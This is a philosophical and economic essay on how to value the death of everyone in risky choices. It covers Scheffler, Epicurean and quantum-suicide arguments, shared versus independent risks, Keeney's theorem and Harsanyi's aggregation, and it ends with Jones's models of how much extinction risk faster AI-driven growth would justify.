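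May's argument also shows that a world without people need not be empty. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to threaten animals only distantly related to us. To compare survival with extinction, we therefore have to ask how animals would fare with and without us.

The person-affecting view may not avoid the problem, even though it ignores people who would never exist, because many people who hold it also think that we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Taken at face value, this asymmetry counts the bad future lives and leaves out the good ones. If one future life in a hundred were as bad as an ordinary life is good, those lives would contain 700 billion life-years of misery, more than twice what existing people would lose by dying. Mogensen argues that the asymmetry does not support opposition to having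 children. Without some such argument, it implies that we should choose extinction.

Clifton mentions another objection to explaining the badness of extinction by a sum of happiness. A dystopia with enough people might contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia. Yet most people think that losing a utopia to extinction would matter terribly, and that losing a dystopia would matter much less or not at all.

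Nobody knows whether the future will be good or bad if we survive, so in practice the value of survival is an expected value over good and bad futures. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a risk-averse chooser should give the bad futures extra weight.

### Why a self-concerned chooser may still care

A purely self-interested person would think dying while others survive is as bad as dying along with everyone else. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that very few people are indifferent between the two. By "afterlife" he means only that other people live on after one's own death.

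Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. The disaster would not shorten their lives, and they would never experience it. Even so, he thinks that hardly anyone would be indifferent and that most people would feel profound dismay. He doubts that they would respond by adding up the joy the asteroid would prevent and subtracting the torture and oppression it would also prevent.

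Many would also lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher may work happily towards a cure that will come only after her death. But if everyone is about to die, she has much less reason to continue, since the cure may never arrive and would help people only briefly if it did. Scheffler expects people to lose motivation for political activism and having children as well, and he thinks that art and scholarship might suffer too.

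Some of this dismay is due to the violent deaths of people we love. To remove that element, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for over 25 years. Everyone can live out a full life, yet humanity is dying out. James portrays an apathetic society, where people lose interest even in sex and the hero finds little pleasure in music or wine. Scheffler assumes that at least the core of this portrayal is accurate, and calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and we don't treat that as a crisis. He concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival does.

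One objection is that people in the novel despair because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Perhaps a generation that had always known it would be the last would be no more troubled by this than we are by our own mortality. Scheffler replies that such people would more likely lack confidence in their activities from the start, though he admits that all these reactions are speculative. Some people might also find enough value in friendship, games and good meals to replace the projects they had lost.

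For a gamble, it matters when the chooser would learn of the disaster. In Scheffler's cases, people spend years knowing that the end is coming. In a lottery that kills everyone within a second, nobody has time to become demoralised, so that part of the argument applies only to people who have to live under a known risk. The other part still applies, because the chooser cares, at the moment of choosing, about what happens after their death. If the researcher dies alone, somebody else may finish her work, but nobody will if everybody dies. A chooser who wants their own projects to succeed therefore has a reason to rank "only the chooser dies" above "all die", even without any concern for strangers as such. This reason does not apply to a chooser who cares only about their own experiences.

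Scheffler's argument gives no ratio like 222, and it may conflict with other preferences. Scheffler's readers care about others outliving them, whereas the soldiers in Gajdos and colleagues' example would rather risk dying together because they care about having company in death.

### Is humanity valuable in itself?

Scheffler observes that we generally want the things we value to last. Johann Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers a similar attitude to the species as a whole. He contrasts two possible reasons for ensuring its long-term survival. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity is valuable in its own right (it has "final value"), and the appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity.

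The second reason does not depend on the number of future people, so it can appeal to someone who thinks that adding happy lives does not make the world better. But it does not settle the size of the gap. If we add a fixed amount for the loss of humanity to the person-affecting sums above, that amount must exceed 313.6 billion life-years, the remaining years of 7.84 billion people, before the step from 99% to 100% is the bigger one. Someone could believe that the end of humanity is an enormous loss and still think it less bad than that many deaths. Frick's view also does not require expressing humanity's value in life-years, and if we do not, the comparison with deaths would need some other basis.

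Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would destroy rational life and civilisation;
- it would cause existing people pain or death;
- it would cause various psychological traumas.

She judges them by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no individual could reasonably reject. On this theory, objections have to come from particular people. She concludes that only the last two reasons count, because civilisation is not a person and people who never exist cannot object.

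This gives a very different result from Parfit's for extinction without early deaths. If people chose to stop having children, and none minded being the last generation, neither of the two admissible reasons would apply. In James's novel, by contrast, people's despair would give them a complaint against anyone who had made them infertile. Scheffler thinks this despair shows that we value future people, whereas Finneron-Burns counts it as an injury to those who feel it.

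In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) question both philosophers' assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. If they can be, the first of the four reasons may be admissible after all.

Finneron-Burns asks about wrongness, which is different from badness. If a volcano wiped out humanity, the outcome might be terrible even if nobody had acted wrongly. Someone who accepts her theory therefore still needs a way to rank "all die" against the other outcomes, for instance when choosing how much to spend on defence against asteroids.

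### The argument that nobody is harmed

All of these views rank everyone's death, even when they disagree about where it belongs. There are also arguments for leaving it out of the ranking. The oldest comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because we do not exist when it has come. His argument may seem especially convincing when everyone dies at once, because nobody suffers or is left to mourn, and the outcome can seem to contain nothing bad.

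Mogensen explains that the most widely accepted view is that a death harms someone to the extent that their life would have gone better without it. On this view, the harm depends on what the person missed, so they don't need to feel anything to be harmed.

It can be hard to decide what to compare a death with. If a bus kills a young woman, we might compare her death with the bus missing her, or with her dying of her injuries a few weeks later. The second comparison makes her death look almost harmless. Similarly, a virus that doesn't kill everyone today might do so next month. In a lottery this difficulty mostly disappears, because the alternative outcomes are already specified. If the alternative to everyone's death is that 8 billion people each live for another 40 years, dying deprives them of those years.

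The Epicurean argument also applies to individual deaths. A person who dies painlessly and alone has no bad experiences either. If that made death harmless, a hermit could reasonably accept a one-in-six chance of painless death in exchange for a penny.

### The argument that only surviving branches count

A more recent argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In the thought experiment known as quantum suicide, such a measurement determines whether a gun fires at a player. The physicist Euan Squires noted that a player who dies instantly in one branch and lives in the other will only ever observe surviving. Some conclude that the player should expect to survive with certainty.

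In a 2001 lecture, David Lewis argued that if this kind of theory is true, people should never expect death. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his reason, that nobody can expect the experience of being dead "because there is no such experience". It replies that people can still have a negative expectation, by not expecting any further experiences. Someone about to fall into a dreamless sleep has a similar expectation about the next few hours.

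Lewis did not recommend playing. He warned that most people who survived in this way would end up crippled, lonely and deathly ill, and never able to die (Lenart 2019, *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*). He took this as a reason to hope that the theory was false, but not as evidence against it.

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, David Papineau responds mainly to a similar argument by Peter J. Lewis. You are invited to spend an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of filling with poison, and if you refuse, you may get an unpleasant but non-lethal punishment. Lewis argues that a believer in many worlds should get in, because their only successor will come out unharmed. Papineau considers three possible reasons to ignore the branch in which you die, and rejects them all.

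The first argument is that only experiences have value, so a branch where you have none is neither good nor bad. Papineau answers that people can sensibly care about things they will never experience, such as whether a secret garden flourishes after their death. Even if the fatal branch is worth nothing, it is worth less than a branch in which you go on living, and expected utility depends on such differences. If the argument worked, it would also work for someone who believed in only one world.

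The second ground is that your probability of survival should be 100%, because every successor who looks around will find that they have survived. Papineau calls this premature renormalisation. A survivor can be certain of having survived only after leaving the box. You have to decide before you get in, when the chance is still 50%.

The last possibility is that a branch exists only if some mind is there to experience it. Dying alone would then differ from dying with everyone else, because other people's minds could keep the branch in existence if only you died, but there would be no branch if everyone did. Papineau remarks that a theory would be little comfort if it gave you a reason to avoid the box but no reason to avoid acts likely to destroy all sentient life. Most versions of the interpretation define branches physically, so they do not imply that branches depend on minds.

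*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* sets aside slow and painful deaths and considers cases such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and kill everyone in its path before they could notice. It argues that believers in many worlds who reject the quantum suicide argument must either accept facts about personal identity or value that go beyond physics, or concede that there is no objective answer about what to expect. Even if there is no objective answer, a chooser can still care about the branches in which nobody survives, and nothing in the physics makes it irrational to want fewer of them.

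### Zero is not the same as nothing

Both arguments treat the outcome with no survivors as if it could drop out of the calculation. Suppose that a gamble kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise yields an outcome worth *u*, while refusing it yields *s* for certain. If everyone's death is worth *x*, the gamble has an expected utility of

(1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × *x*.

If we leave out the fatal outcome and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, the gamble is worth

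(1 − *p*) × *u* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *u*.

The probability of death no longer appears in the comparison, so under this rule we should accept the gamble at any risk short of certainty whenever *u* is even slightly larger than *s*. For example, if refusing is worth 100 and surviving with the prize is worth 101, we should accept a 99% chance that everyone dies.

The result is very different if everyone's death has a value of zero (*x* = 0). The same gamble is then worth 0.01 × 101, or 1.01, far below 100. On these numbers, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk of everyone's death is below about 1%. This limit is the acceptance threshold, the highest probability of everyone's death at which a gamble still beats its alternative. So a person can agree with Epicurus that an outcome without anyone in it is worth exactly zero and still refuse almost every gamble of this kind.

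In the first formula, the expected utility equals *u* only if *x* equals *u*. Leaving out everyone's death therefore means treating it as exactly as good as winning the prize, which nobody in this debate believes. An average view makes the same mistake if it skips this outcome because the outcome has no average.

The three coins show the same problem with ignoring "all die". If we leave that outcome out, the shared coin guarantees that everyone lives, the two separate coins give a one-third chance of each remaining outcome, and the opposed coins still kill one side for certain. The shared coin would then rank best by far, even though it is the most likely of the three to kill everyone, and it would still do so if it killed everyone 99 times out of 100.

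We can safely ignore extinction only when our choice affects neither its probability nor how bad it would be. In that case, *p* × *x* is the same for every option and doesn't change their ranking. This is true for a person choosing between two pension plans, but not for a government deciding whether to build more nuclear weapons, because its choice may change *p*.

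## Is one shared risk better or worse than many separate ones?

The economist Steven Landsburg applied the contrast between shared and separate coins to all of humanity in The Big Questions' *Nightmare Scenarios* (2012). An evil alien can flip one coin and destroy all human life if it lands heads, or flip seven billion coins, one for each person, and kill those whose coins land heads. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of dying and the expected death toll is 3.5 billion.

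If one coin toss decides the fate of all seven billion people, either nobody dies or everybody does. With a separate toss for each person, the death toll will almost certainly be within about 125,000 of 3.5 billion, and the chance that everybody dies is one in a number with more than two billion digits.

Landsburg gives an argument for each side. Someone thinking of their own life should prefer the single coin, because a survivor keeps all their loved ones, whereas separate coins would kill about half of them. But the single coin has a 50% chance of preventing all future generations. With separate coins, the survivors would go on having children and eventually forget the alien. Landsburg thinks that a person's choice reveals how much they believe we owe to future people.

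The choice may not reveal that much. One of his readers would choose separate coins even if the alien had sterilised everybody first, because some people would survive. Someone who counts only the remaining years of people now alive has no reason to prefer either option, because the expected loss is the same. If we add the trillion future lives imagined earlier, the expected loss is about 35 trillion years with the single coin and only about 160 billion with separate coins. A preference for the single coin must therefore come from something other than the number of years lost, such as grief, or the collapse of businesses and governments that another reader expected if half of humanity died.

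### What the others' survival is worth

With only two parties, we can measure this extra consideration exactly. Let *k* be the worth of the others' survival if the chooser lives, minus its worth if the chooser dies:

*k* = [u(all live) − u(only the others die)] − [u(only the chooser dies) − u(all die)].

Now take the three coins from the first section. The shared coin is worth half of u(all live) plus half of u(all die). The opposed coins are worth half of each of the other two utilities, and the separate coins are worth a quarter of all four. Subtracting one from another gives

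shared − separate = *k*/4, and separate − opposed = *k*/4.

If *k* is positive, the shared coin is best and the opposed coins are worst. If *k* is negative, the order reverses, and if it is zero, all three are equally good. The separate coins always come in the middle because they amount to an even chance of getting the shared coin or the opposed coins.

| The chooser | All live | Only the chooser dies | Only the others die | All die | *k* |
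|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds up a fixed value for each side | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| would grieve for the others | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| wants someone to carry on | 100 | 70 | 60 | 0 | −30 |

Grief and loneliness make surviving alone worse, which raises *k*. A wish to spare the others grief raises it too, and one of Landsburg's readers said he might prefer the shared coin because his spouse would be miserable without him. A wish to leave someone behind to bring up the children, finish the work or remember the dead lowers *k*. Many people have reasons of both kinds, and the sign of *k* depends on which are stronger.

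The same number, *k*, applies to any pair of risks. If we hold each side's chance of death fixed and raise the chance that all die by one percentage point, the chance that all live must also rise by one point, and the chance of each outcome in which only one side dies must fall by one point. Expected utility then changes by *k*/100.

For someone who wants to avoid a joint death, making small risks independent achieves nearly as much as making them opposed, which is not true of coin tosses. If each side has a 1% chance of death, the probability that both die is 1% when they share the risk, 0.01% when the risks are independent, and zero when the risks are opposed. Going from shared to independent risks therefore changes expected utility by 0.0099*k*, and going from independent to opposed risks changes it by only 0.0001*k*.

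### Families, presidents and couples

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes two groups with opposite attitudes to travelling together. One is the US President and Vice President, who take separate planes so that one crash cannot kill both. If each flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing, separate planes cut the chance of losing both leaders from one in a thousand to one in a million, but nearly double the chance of losing at least one. A country that mainly needs somebody in charge should accept that trade-off.

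The other group is a family of four in an example by the economist Thomas Schelling. They can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take one plane each, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all live and a 25% chance that they all die. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade the family to fly together, and that society should encourage them to.

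Families can also have a negative *k*. Some parents fly separately so that a single crash would not orphan their children. One of Landsburg's readers called this irrational for parents who still drive together, but they may do so just because taking two cars on every trip is too much trouble.

Landsburg's follow-up on The Big Questions, *After the Nightmare* (2012), describes a case where people's wishes beforehand conflict with the survivors' happiness afterwards. You must kill two of four people, who form two happily married couples without children. You can kill one random member of each couple or both members of one random couple. All four ask you to kill one from each couple, so that a loving spouse will remember whoever dies. Within each couple, this option works like the opposed coins, and killing a whole couple works like the shared coin.

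A reader put numbers on their wishes. Surviving is worth 3 points, plus 1 if one's spouse also survives, and dying while one's spouse survives is worth 2, so *k* is 1 − 2, or −1. Each person expects 2.5 points if you split the couples and 2 if you don't, so their request makes sense. Afterwards, however, the survivors have a total of 6 points if you split the couples (3 for each of two widowed people) and 8 if you don't (4 for each member of the surviving couple). The ranking changes because these totals leave out the 2 points for each person who died while their spouse survived. If we include those points, splitting the couples gives the higher total, 10 to 8.

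Landsburg leaves them out because he sees deferring to people's wishes as a way to make them happy, and the dead cannot be happy. If the situation arose only once, he would tell all four that he had agreed to their request, and then kill one couple. If it were likely to recur, he might keep his word so that future couples could trust him. Other readers suggested killing one person and then letting the remaining three vote again. The four would no longer be unanimous after the first death, because the intact couple would outvote the bereaved spouse.

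But the first victim never agreed to a second vote. On Landsburg's view, a promise to a dying person also becomes worthless once the person dies, except for its effect on others who may need to rely on such promises. People care about what happens after they die, as argued in the previous section, and it is odd to count those wishes when they choose but ignore them once they have died.

Both options kill exactly two people and give each person a 50% chance of death, so a planner who knows only each person's risk and the distribution of the death toll can't tell them apart. The options differ in who dies with whom, which fits the phrase "shared destinies" in the title of Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli's paper.

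### Keeney's theorem

In these examples, everyone faces the same risk. When risks are unequal, it may seem fairer to even them out, for instance by moving some of the danger from a chemical plant's neighbours to people who live further away. This aim is called risk equity. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that it conflicts with catastrophe aversion, the preference for a less variable death toll when expected deaths are equal.

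The proof for two people is short. Suppose that their risks are independent and equal *p* + *e* and *p* − *e*. Then

- the chance that both die is (*p* + *e*)(*p* − *e*) = *p*² − *e*²;
- the chance that neither dies is (1 − *p* − *e*)(1 − *p* + *e*) = (1 − *p*)² − *e*².

If we give each of them a risk of *p* instead, the chance that both die becomes *p*² and the chance that neither dies becomes (1 − *p*)². Both chances go up by *e*², so the chance of exactly one death falls by 2*e*². The expected number of deaths is still 2*p*, but the actual number varies more. For example, if risks of 50% and 25% become 37.5% each, the chance of two deaths rises from 12.5% to about 14.1%, and the chance of none rises from 37.5% to about 39.1%.

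Keeney's planner has a utility function *f* that depends only on the number of deaths. This planner prefers the equal risks exactly when *f*(0) + *f*(2) is greater than 2*f*(1), which means preferring an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. Such a planner is risk-seeking about the death toll and has a positive *k*, because *k* equals *f*(0) − 2*f*(1) + *f*(2) when both middle outcomes count as one death. A catastrophe-averse planner has a negative *k*, so nobody who judges only by the death toll can both prefer the equal risks and be catastrophe-averse.

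Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove the result for any number of independent risks. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths and no planner with a concave *f*, for whom each further death is at least as bad as the last, would prefer the first. Evening out the risks of any two people makes the distribution more catastrophic. If we start with one person who is certain to die and *N* − 1 who are safe, we can keep evening out the risks until each person has an independent risk of 1/*N*. According to *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a preference for equity therefore implies preferring these independent risks to the certain loss of one unidentified life.

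This last implication shows a weakness in the framework. If we choose the one victim by lot, everybody has the same 1/*N* risk and exactly one person dies, which is about the best arrangement for someone who wants both equal risks and a stable toll. Keeney's planner cannot recognise its fairness, because a utility function over death tolls gives the same value to one death by lot as to the certain death of a particular person.

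### When the risks are not independent

When people draw lots, share a vehicle or face an epidemic, one person's fate depends on another's. Bernard and colleagues show how this dependence can change Keeney's result. They begin with independent risks of 50% and 25%, then equalise them at 37.5% in three ways.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, independent risks | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
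| Equal risks, slightly opposed | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Equal risks, never both | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Equal risks, fully shared | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Greater equality leaves the distribution of deaths unchanged in the second row, but makes it less catastrophic in the third and more catastrophic in the last.

For two people with a given number of expected deaths, a lottery becomes more catastrophic exactly when the chance that both die goes up. If their individual risks are *p* and *q*, this chance equals

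*pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where ρ is the correlation between the risks. After equalisation it is 9/64 + ρ × 15/64, compared with 8/64 before. The two are equal when ρ is −1/15. Evening out these risks therefore increases the spread unless it also makes them opposed by at least that much. More generally, as Rheinberger and Treich note, Keeney's conflict remains whenever the transfer of risk does not reduce the correlation.

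Rheinberger and Treich also quote a 1990 conclusion by Lichtenstein and colleagues that we can achieve only one of three goals: minimising deaths, risk equity and avoiding catastrophes. This conclusion is too strong if we can control how the risks depend on each other. When at least one of two people has to die, the opposed coins give them equal risks, rule out both dying and keep the number of deaths as low as possible.

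With more than two people, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine the chance that everyone dies. Suppose separate fair coins decide whether Ann and Bob die, and Carl dies exactly when one of them dies and the other survives. Any two of the three risks are independent, but all three people can never die together. If Carl instead dies exactly when Ann and Bob both die or both survive, any two risks are still independent, but there is a 25% chance that all three die. With three separate coins, the chance is 12.5%. The average number of deaths is 1.5 in all three cases, and the variance is also the same. An analyst who checks for common causes two people at a time could therefore miss whether the chance of losing everyone is zero or 25%.

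### Harsanyi's argument and Diamond's objection

John Harsanyi's 1955 argument implies that none of these differences matter if people care only about their own survival. He proposed that a social planner should maximise the sum of individual utilities, as someone would if they did not know which member of society they were going to be. That person would have a 50% chance of dying under the shared coin, the separate coins or the opposed coins, and so would have no reason to prefer any of them.

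Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from three assumptions: each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the planner's preferences do too, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone affected is. For the three coins, the last assumption is enough. If everyone involved cares only about their own survival, they are all indifferent, so the planner must be too.

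Indifference does not follow if people care about each other. In Schelling's family, everyone's utility already includes the pain of bereavement, so adding up their utilities gives a reason to let them fly together. Harsanyi's planner can have a *k* other than zero, but only if it comes from the utilities of the people at risk.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case in which exactly one of two people must die. We can let a particular person die, or toss a coin to decide who dies. A planner who values both lives equally considers either death equally bad. The independence axiom then implies that a coin toss between the two deaths can't be better than either one. Most people think the coin toss is better, because it gives both people a chance of surviving.

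A defender of Harsanyi may ask why the planner should not toss the coin again once it has picked a victim, since that person now faces certain death and the other is safe. The natural answer is that the victim has already had a fair chance. But then the value of an outcome depends on how it came about, so we can describe a death after a fair toss as a different outcome from a death without one, and the conflict with the independence axiom disappears.

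Diamond's case gives a reason to prefer a coin toss to the certain death of a chosen person. It doesn't favour a shared coin over separate or opposed ones, because all three give everyone an equal chance. Other ideas of fairness may favour the shared coin. Peter Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) examines six axioms for dividing a given number of expected deaths among the four outcomes for two people, and works out which axioms are compatible with each other.

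### Fair chances and equal outcomes

A planner can judge fairness by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by the possible outcomes (ex post). Rheinberger and Treich apply several rules of both kinds to Diamond's example, with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying. The table uses the square root for rules that need a curve to give priority to the worse off.

| Rule | Shared coin | Opposed coins | One chosen person dies |
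|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priority to people with worse prospects | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Priority to people who end up worse off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe-sensitive rule | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The second rule applies the curve to each person's chance of survival and captures Diamond's concern. Like any rule that depends only on individual prospects, it ranks the shared coin and the opposed coins equally. The third rule applies the curve to each person's final utility, which makes no difference here because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1.

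Marc Fleurbaey proposed the fourth rule, which scores each outcome by the level of utility that would be equally good if everybody had it. When one person lives and the other dies, the average of the square roots is ½, so this level is ½ squared, or 0.25. The shared coin ranks first because it never leaves one person alive and the other dead. The catastrophe-sensitive rule comes from Bommier and Zuber. When its parameter is positive, joint survival is worth less than twice the survival of one person. At ½, the value used in the table, joint survival is worth 1.5, and the opposed coins rank first because somebody always survives.

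These last two rules can override what everybody wants. Suppose the two people could each face a 34% risk of death, with no chance of dying together. Under Fleurbaey's rule with the square root, this is worth 0.49, less than the shared coin, so the planner would choose the shared coin and expose both people to a 50% risk. The catastrophe-sensitive planner makes the opposite mistake and prefers the opposed coins, with their 50% risks, to a shared 40% risk, which is worth 0.9. If the two people care only about their own survival, both would object to either decision.

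One might reply that the planner knows something the two people may ignore when they think only of their own chances, for example that the opposed coins are certain to kill exactly one of them. That could be a reason to choose the shared coin in a tie, but it hardly seems to justify an extra 16 percentage points of risk for everyone.

Conflicts between fair prospects and good outcomes are less common when people can only live or die than when they can end up at many levels of well-being. *Evaluating life or death prospects* finds more ways to respect both kinds of aim in the life-or-death case.

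### Are deaths worse when they happen together?

Rheinberger and Treich report that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will kill 200 for certain. He would give priority to the first because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people.

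That is plausible, since the survivors would have to manage without most of their doctors, farmers and engineers. But it is a claim about the further effects of the deaths. Neither a plane crash with 200 victims nor 200 fatal car accidents would make a society collapse, so the claim gives no reason to think the crash is worse.

The further effects can also favour a shared risk. Suppose humanity consists of two halves of 4 billion people each, and a fair coin toss determines whether each half lives or dies. The halves can have separate coins or share one. If either half could rebuild civilisation alone, a trillion future lives of 70 years each will follow with probability ¾ under separate coins and ½ under a shared coin, so separate coins are better by 17.5 trillion life-years. If neither half can carry on without the other, perhaps because one grows all the food and the other makes all the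 medicine, those lives will follow with probability ¼ under separate coins and ½ under a shared coin, so the shared coin is better by 17.5 trillion life-years. The value of *k* is −70 trillion life-years in the first case and +70 trillion in the second.

Separate risks are therefore safer for a group whose members can replace one another, but more dangerous for a group whose members all need each other. Landsburg's seven billion coins are a good option for the species because a random half of humanity could almost certainly keep it going. A spacecraft crew in which each member has an indispensable skill would do better with one coin.

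Some regulators build an aversion to large accidents into their safety limits. They draw a line on a graph with logarithmic scales to set the maximum frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. If the line has a slope of one, the maximum for accidents that kill 100 or more people is a hundredth of the maximum for accidents that kill at least one. With a slope of two, which expresses catastrophe aversion, it is a ten-thousandth. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis, and most of the surveys they review find that people are not averse to catastrophes in this sense.

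### Evolution and shared gambles

Another of Landsburg's readers attributed our horror of extinction to natural selection. Separate coins would leave many carriers of a person's genes alive, but a single coin for everyone might kill them all. Landsburg replied that evolution can have shaped our preferences only for situations our ancestors faced. The reader answered that our ancestors did face choices in which taking a personal risk could save the whole tribe.

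The economist Arthur Robson argues that natural selection favours creatures that prefer individual gambles to shared ones with the same odds. His evolutionary argument does not depend on aliens or the end of the species. Imagine two types of animal that live for one generation, with every animal having an even chance of leaving one offspring or four. Outcomes are independent for animals of the first type but depend on the weather for the second, so all members of the second type leave one offspring in a bad year and four in a good one.

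An animal of either type has an average of 2.5 offspring. A large population of the first type grows by a factor of about 2.5 in each generation. The second type quadruples in good years and stays the same size in bad ones, so it typically grows by a factor of four over two generations, or two per generation. After 20 generations with equally many good and bad years, the first type outnumbers the second by about 87 to one. The *expected* number of animals is the same for both types, but for the second it depends on rare runs of good years.

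If a bad year kills every animal before it can breed, the difference is greater still. A type whose members share a 50% risk of such a year in each generation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 20 generations, however fast it multiplies in good years. But if its members take the same risk separately, the type can keep growing as long as survivors leave more than two offspring each.

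This could explain a dislike of shared risks, but it does not justify one, because natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and people may care about other things. Natural selection also does not favour separate risks in every case. Landsburg's reader suggested that a young, childless person should share a risk with their spouse, because they will probably leave more descendants if the spouse survives with them. The reader also suggested that older parents of young children should keep their risks separate, so that one of them lives to raise the children.

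## How large a risk of everyone's death do expected-utility models accept?

Anyone who gives everyone's death a finite value will accept some risk of it for a large enough benefit. The two main models of this trade-off are about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might make people far richer or longer-lived but might also kill them all. The highest risk these models accept ranges from about 1% to almost 100%, and most of the spread comes from a few assumptions.

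### The threshold for a single gamble

As before, let *s* be the value of refusing a gamble, *u* the value of winning it and *x* the value of everyone's death. Setting the gamble's expected utility equal to *s* gives the acceptance threshold:

*p* = (*u* − *s*) ÷ (*u* − *x*).

This is the gain from winning divided by the whole distance between winning and everyone's death.

If we assign everyone's death a value of zero, the threshold becomes 1 − *s*/*u*. A prize that makes survival 10% better then justifies a risk of up to 9%, one that makes it twice as good justifies up to 50%, and one that makes it ten times as good justifies up to 90%. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much better than the present an outcome could be, which is hard to determine.

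### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth would justify. In his first model, society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. Society chooses the number of years in advance, then faces all the risk and receives all the growth at once. Survivors keep the new level of consumption forever. Population size and the discount rate do not affect the choice, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

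Whether to run the AI for another year depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, where consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The extra growth adds 10%, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop once it reaches ten years of consumption.

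How soon they reach that point depends on gamma, the number for how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to each curve, so that a year at today's consumption is always worth 6. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the utility of a year is

- 6 + log *c* at γ = 1,
- 7 − 1/*c* at γ = 2,
- 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) at γ = 3.

With logarithmic utility, people should stop only after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich as today and have run a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3 the total risk is about 2%.

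These figures are the risks a planner would choose to run, which are lower than the highest risks the planner would accept. Offered a single chance to become 55 times as rich, the planner with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%. When free to choose the number of years, the same planner stops at 33% because further growth would not be worth the extra risk.

Jones describes his annual risks as made up, and the results are very sensitive to them. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, the expected loss in the first year is worth 12% of a year's consumption and the gain only 10%, so nobody should switch it on at any of these values of γ. If the annual risk is instead halved from 1% to 0.5%, the planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 140 years, and the total risk of extinction rises from a third to a half. At γ = 2, the same change raises the total risk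 only from about 4% to about 5%.

Rich and poor people would also disagree. At γ = 2, someone who consumes $80,000 a year values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption and should refuse even the 1% risk. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year should want to run the AI for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%.

The first model assumes no growth without the AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk of everyone's death, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%.

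### What infinite wealth is worth

Jones's second model also includes ordinary growth, and its results are acceptance thresholds in the strict sense. Society either never uses the AI or accepts a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With the AI, if humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year for ever or, in an extreme version, becomes infinite at once. The table also shows results for an AI that halves the death rate.

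| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7% because a year of life, worth 6 today, can never be worth more than 7, however much people consume. A permanent jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 anyway, and with Jones's discounting it supplies half of the possible gain, which leaves about 7%.

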